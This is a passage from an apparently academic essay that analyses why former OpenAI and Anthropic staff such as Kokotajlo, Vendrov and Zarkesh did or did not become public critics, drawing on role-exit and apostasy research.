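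By November he was losing motivation. He had expected to help decide how to use the technology for good, but his colleagues had already made most of those decisions and were working on things like automated customer support. He also doubted that the company's alignment research would work on much more capable models. But his colleagues were brilliant and the leaders responded well to criticism. He told himself to be more open-minded, and writes, "I swallow my doubts."

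In December a friend told him that he was obviously unhappy at work. He agreed, but he couldn't win the arguments with his colleagues, so he decided to look for better evidence and work harder. When he told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager told him to work more hours to fit them in.

Vendrov suppressed his doubts, which resembles domination by the positive side. The friend at the opera resembles the friends of Ebaugh's interviewees, who noticed the interviewees' doubts early. But most of Vendrov's doubts were about the work and whether it would succeed. He liked the people and found the arguments persuasive. The scenes give little evidence of whether he defined himself through the company, so "mixed attitude" is the safer description.

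On the same day, he published a second piece, *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026), which he calls "an attempt to narrativize" and begins with the physicists who tested the first atomic bomb. He writes that a "fear-greed complex" paralyzed him at Anthropic and is now everywhere in the San Francisco Bay Area, so he does not treat it as a fault peculiar to Anthropic. Unlike most former staff, he separates what he remembers from the story he makes of it, so readers can compare the two pieces.

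The memories are selective too. Vendrov wrote little down at the time, gives only the gist of conversations, and warns that the memoir does not describe what Anthropic is like. He chose emotionally intense moments partly because he remembers them best and partly because describing them respects the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Other former staff may make the same choice. If agreements let people describe their feelings but not the company's decisions, feelings will be more prominent in published accounts than they were in people's private reasons for leaving, and questions of identity will seem more important than they were.

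### From former employee to public critic

Ebaugh's work on leaving roles and Bromley's on apostates suggest four steps by which someone can build a public role on having left. The person gives something up to leave, journalists and lawmakers want to hear from them, they find new allies, and they tell their story repeatedly. The cases fit these steps unevenly.

| | Costly exit | Demand | New allies | Retelling |
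|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kokotajlo** | Expected to lose most of his family's wealth | Press, podcasts, Senate | Lawyers and well-known scientists | Since 2024 |
| **Adler** | No well-known sacrifice | Press, podcasts | Largely the same as Kokotajlo's | Since 2025 |
| **Zarkesh** | Unclear | Press coverage within days | People at other AI companies | One letter |
| **Vendrov** | Unclear | Little | None evident | Two pieces on one day |
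| **Sharma** | Unclear | Invitations he had not expected | None evident | Wanted a period of quiet |

Making a sacrifice to leave can make other people believe the leaver. It might also make the leaver more committed, since Pratt and Rosa's work suggests that people become attached to choices they made despite the drawbacks. Only the first effect is visible in Kokotajlo's case. Readers on a safety community forum admired his refusal to sign, and one suggested that funders reward it with money or recognition. Showing the second effect would require knowing how committed he was before he refused. Such a sacrifice isn't necessary for becoming a regular critic, since Adler became one without any comparable sacrifice that the public knows of.

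Demand for former employees' accounts is easier to document. Newton (2026) explains in *The AI safety vibe shift* that AI companies are flawed messengers about the danger because people can accuse them of marketing, shifting blame or trying to shape regulation in their favour. A former employee has inside knowledge and is harder to accuse of these things. Editors also like to mention the company affiliation. In September 2026, the International Business Times UK headline *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026) called Kokotajlo an OpenAI researcher more than two years after he had left, although the article described him correctly.

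But people can turn the role down. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Mrinank Sharma says he was surprised by invitations to podcasts and news programmes after his resignation letter spread. He had only wanted to say goodbye before a period of quiet. The label can also fade. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces Kokotajlo as one of two researchers with different forecasts and doesn't mention OpenAI. By then Kokotajlo's newsletter had more than 29,000 subscribers, so he no longer needed his old job to get an audience.

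The former OpenAI staff found prominent allies. According to Obsolete, more than 30 people signed the April 2025 open letter, including civil-society leaders, legal scholars and Nobel laureates such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. But Kokotajlo had belonged to the safety community before he joined OpenAI, so some of his allies were old friends. Zarkesh's contacts at other companies are a better example of new allies, but they seem to have made him friendlier to his old employer's rival, and in his letter he asks the two companies to cooperate. Bromley's apostates, by contrast, join a campaign against the group they left.

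Bryan Wilson would expect a story to become more damning with retelling, but Kokotajlo's has changed little. In 2024 he said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. In 2026 he told the senators the same thing, adding that he had also wanted to speak more freely. His refusal to sign the agreement supports the added reason. Adler gives a long account of OpenAI's changing culture in Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, but there is no comparable account from his time at the company to check it against. Zarkesh and Vendrov have only just started telling their stories.

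To learn how often these steps lead to a public role, researchers would need to study everyone who left a company in a given year, including those who gave up a lot to leave and then said nothing.

### Leavers who did not become critics

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He wanted to work on problems that affect the whole industry, with fewer limits on what he could publish and less risk of bias. He later founded an organization that promotes independent audits of AI companies. He has criticized OpenAI, including its account of how it released an early model, but he has generally treated it as one company among several. His wish for independence fits neutral identification.

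Others went to competitors. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, which is what one would expect of someone who still believed in the mission but distrusted the executives. VKTR reports that Dylan Scandinaro moved the other way, leaving safety research at Anthropic for OpenAI, and that Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur left Anthropic to "start something new". Changing jobs is ordinary and does not reveal what Scandinaro felt about either company, though he had a good opportunity to speak out if he had come to see Anthropic as the enemy.

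A third group continued safety work outside the companies. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind raised concerns about increasingly capable systems and moved to independent safety research. Cullen O'Keefe left OpenAI to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI. He said he had no non-disparagement obligation to OpenAI, so he was free to attack the company but went to do related work instead.

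The largest group may be people who said almost nothing publicly. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that departures had cut the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI from about 30 to about 16 within months. Only five former OpenAI employees signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name, and some of them had left well before this period. Even if all five had been among the roughly 14 who left, most of that group would not have signed by name. Some of the others may have agreed with the whole letter, so the number of signatures doesn't show what they thought.

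### Why they speak when they do

Legal restrictions explain some of the timing of former staff's public statements. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, announced in early 2024 that he had resigned and answered "no comment" when someone asked why. In June, after OpenAI began releasing people from the non-disparagement terms, he signed the "Right to Warn" letter under his own name. His first answer did not reflect a loss of interest in the company. Silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore almost useless as evidence of de-identification. Kokotajlo is still not entirely free to speak, because he remains bound by confidentiality terms he accepted when he joined.

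Some of what former staff say reflects information that emerged after they left. Kokotajlo's sharpest complaints in the Senate were about incidents in 2026, which he knew about much as any well-informed outsider would. After Zarkesh resigned, OpenAI published its perplexity losses, which gave him a reason to think better of the company. Vendrov, by contrast, described events he had known about for years. He writes that he felt compelled to share them because the companies are so powerful and the public knows so little about how they work.

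Money could explain silence better than it explains criticism. Shareholders have the most reason to keep quiet shortly before their shares become easy to sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, reports that Anthropic filed to go public in the last week of October 2026. Vendrov published in the same week and Zarkesh a month later, so if they still own shares, speaking out then could have cost them money. Vendrov had pledged to donate two-thirds of his shares, which would reduce his own stake but not the value of the gift. Critics can also benefit from speaking out, since newsletters need readers and nonprofits need donors who think AI is dangerous, though Kokotajlo could not have counted on either when he risked most of his family's wealth.

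The strongest rival explanation for Kokotajlo is that his beliefs didn't change. In 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, he published a year-by-year forecast of AI progress up to 2026. He kept forecasting during and after the job, and he didn't need to define himself against OpenAI to continue. His trust in the company's leaders did change while he was there. The explanation also works fairly well for Brundage, who left to continue much the same work elsewhere. It works badly for Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic believing that it would make the world safer and that OpenAI was careless, and now has doubts about both.
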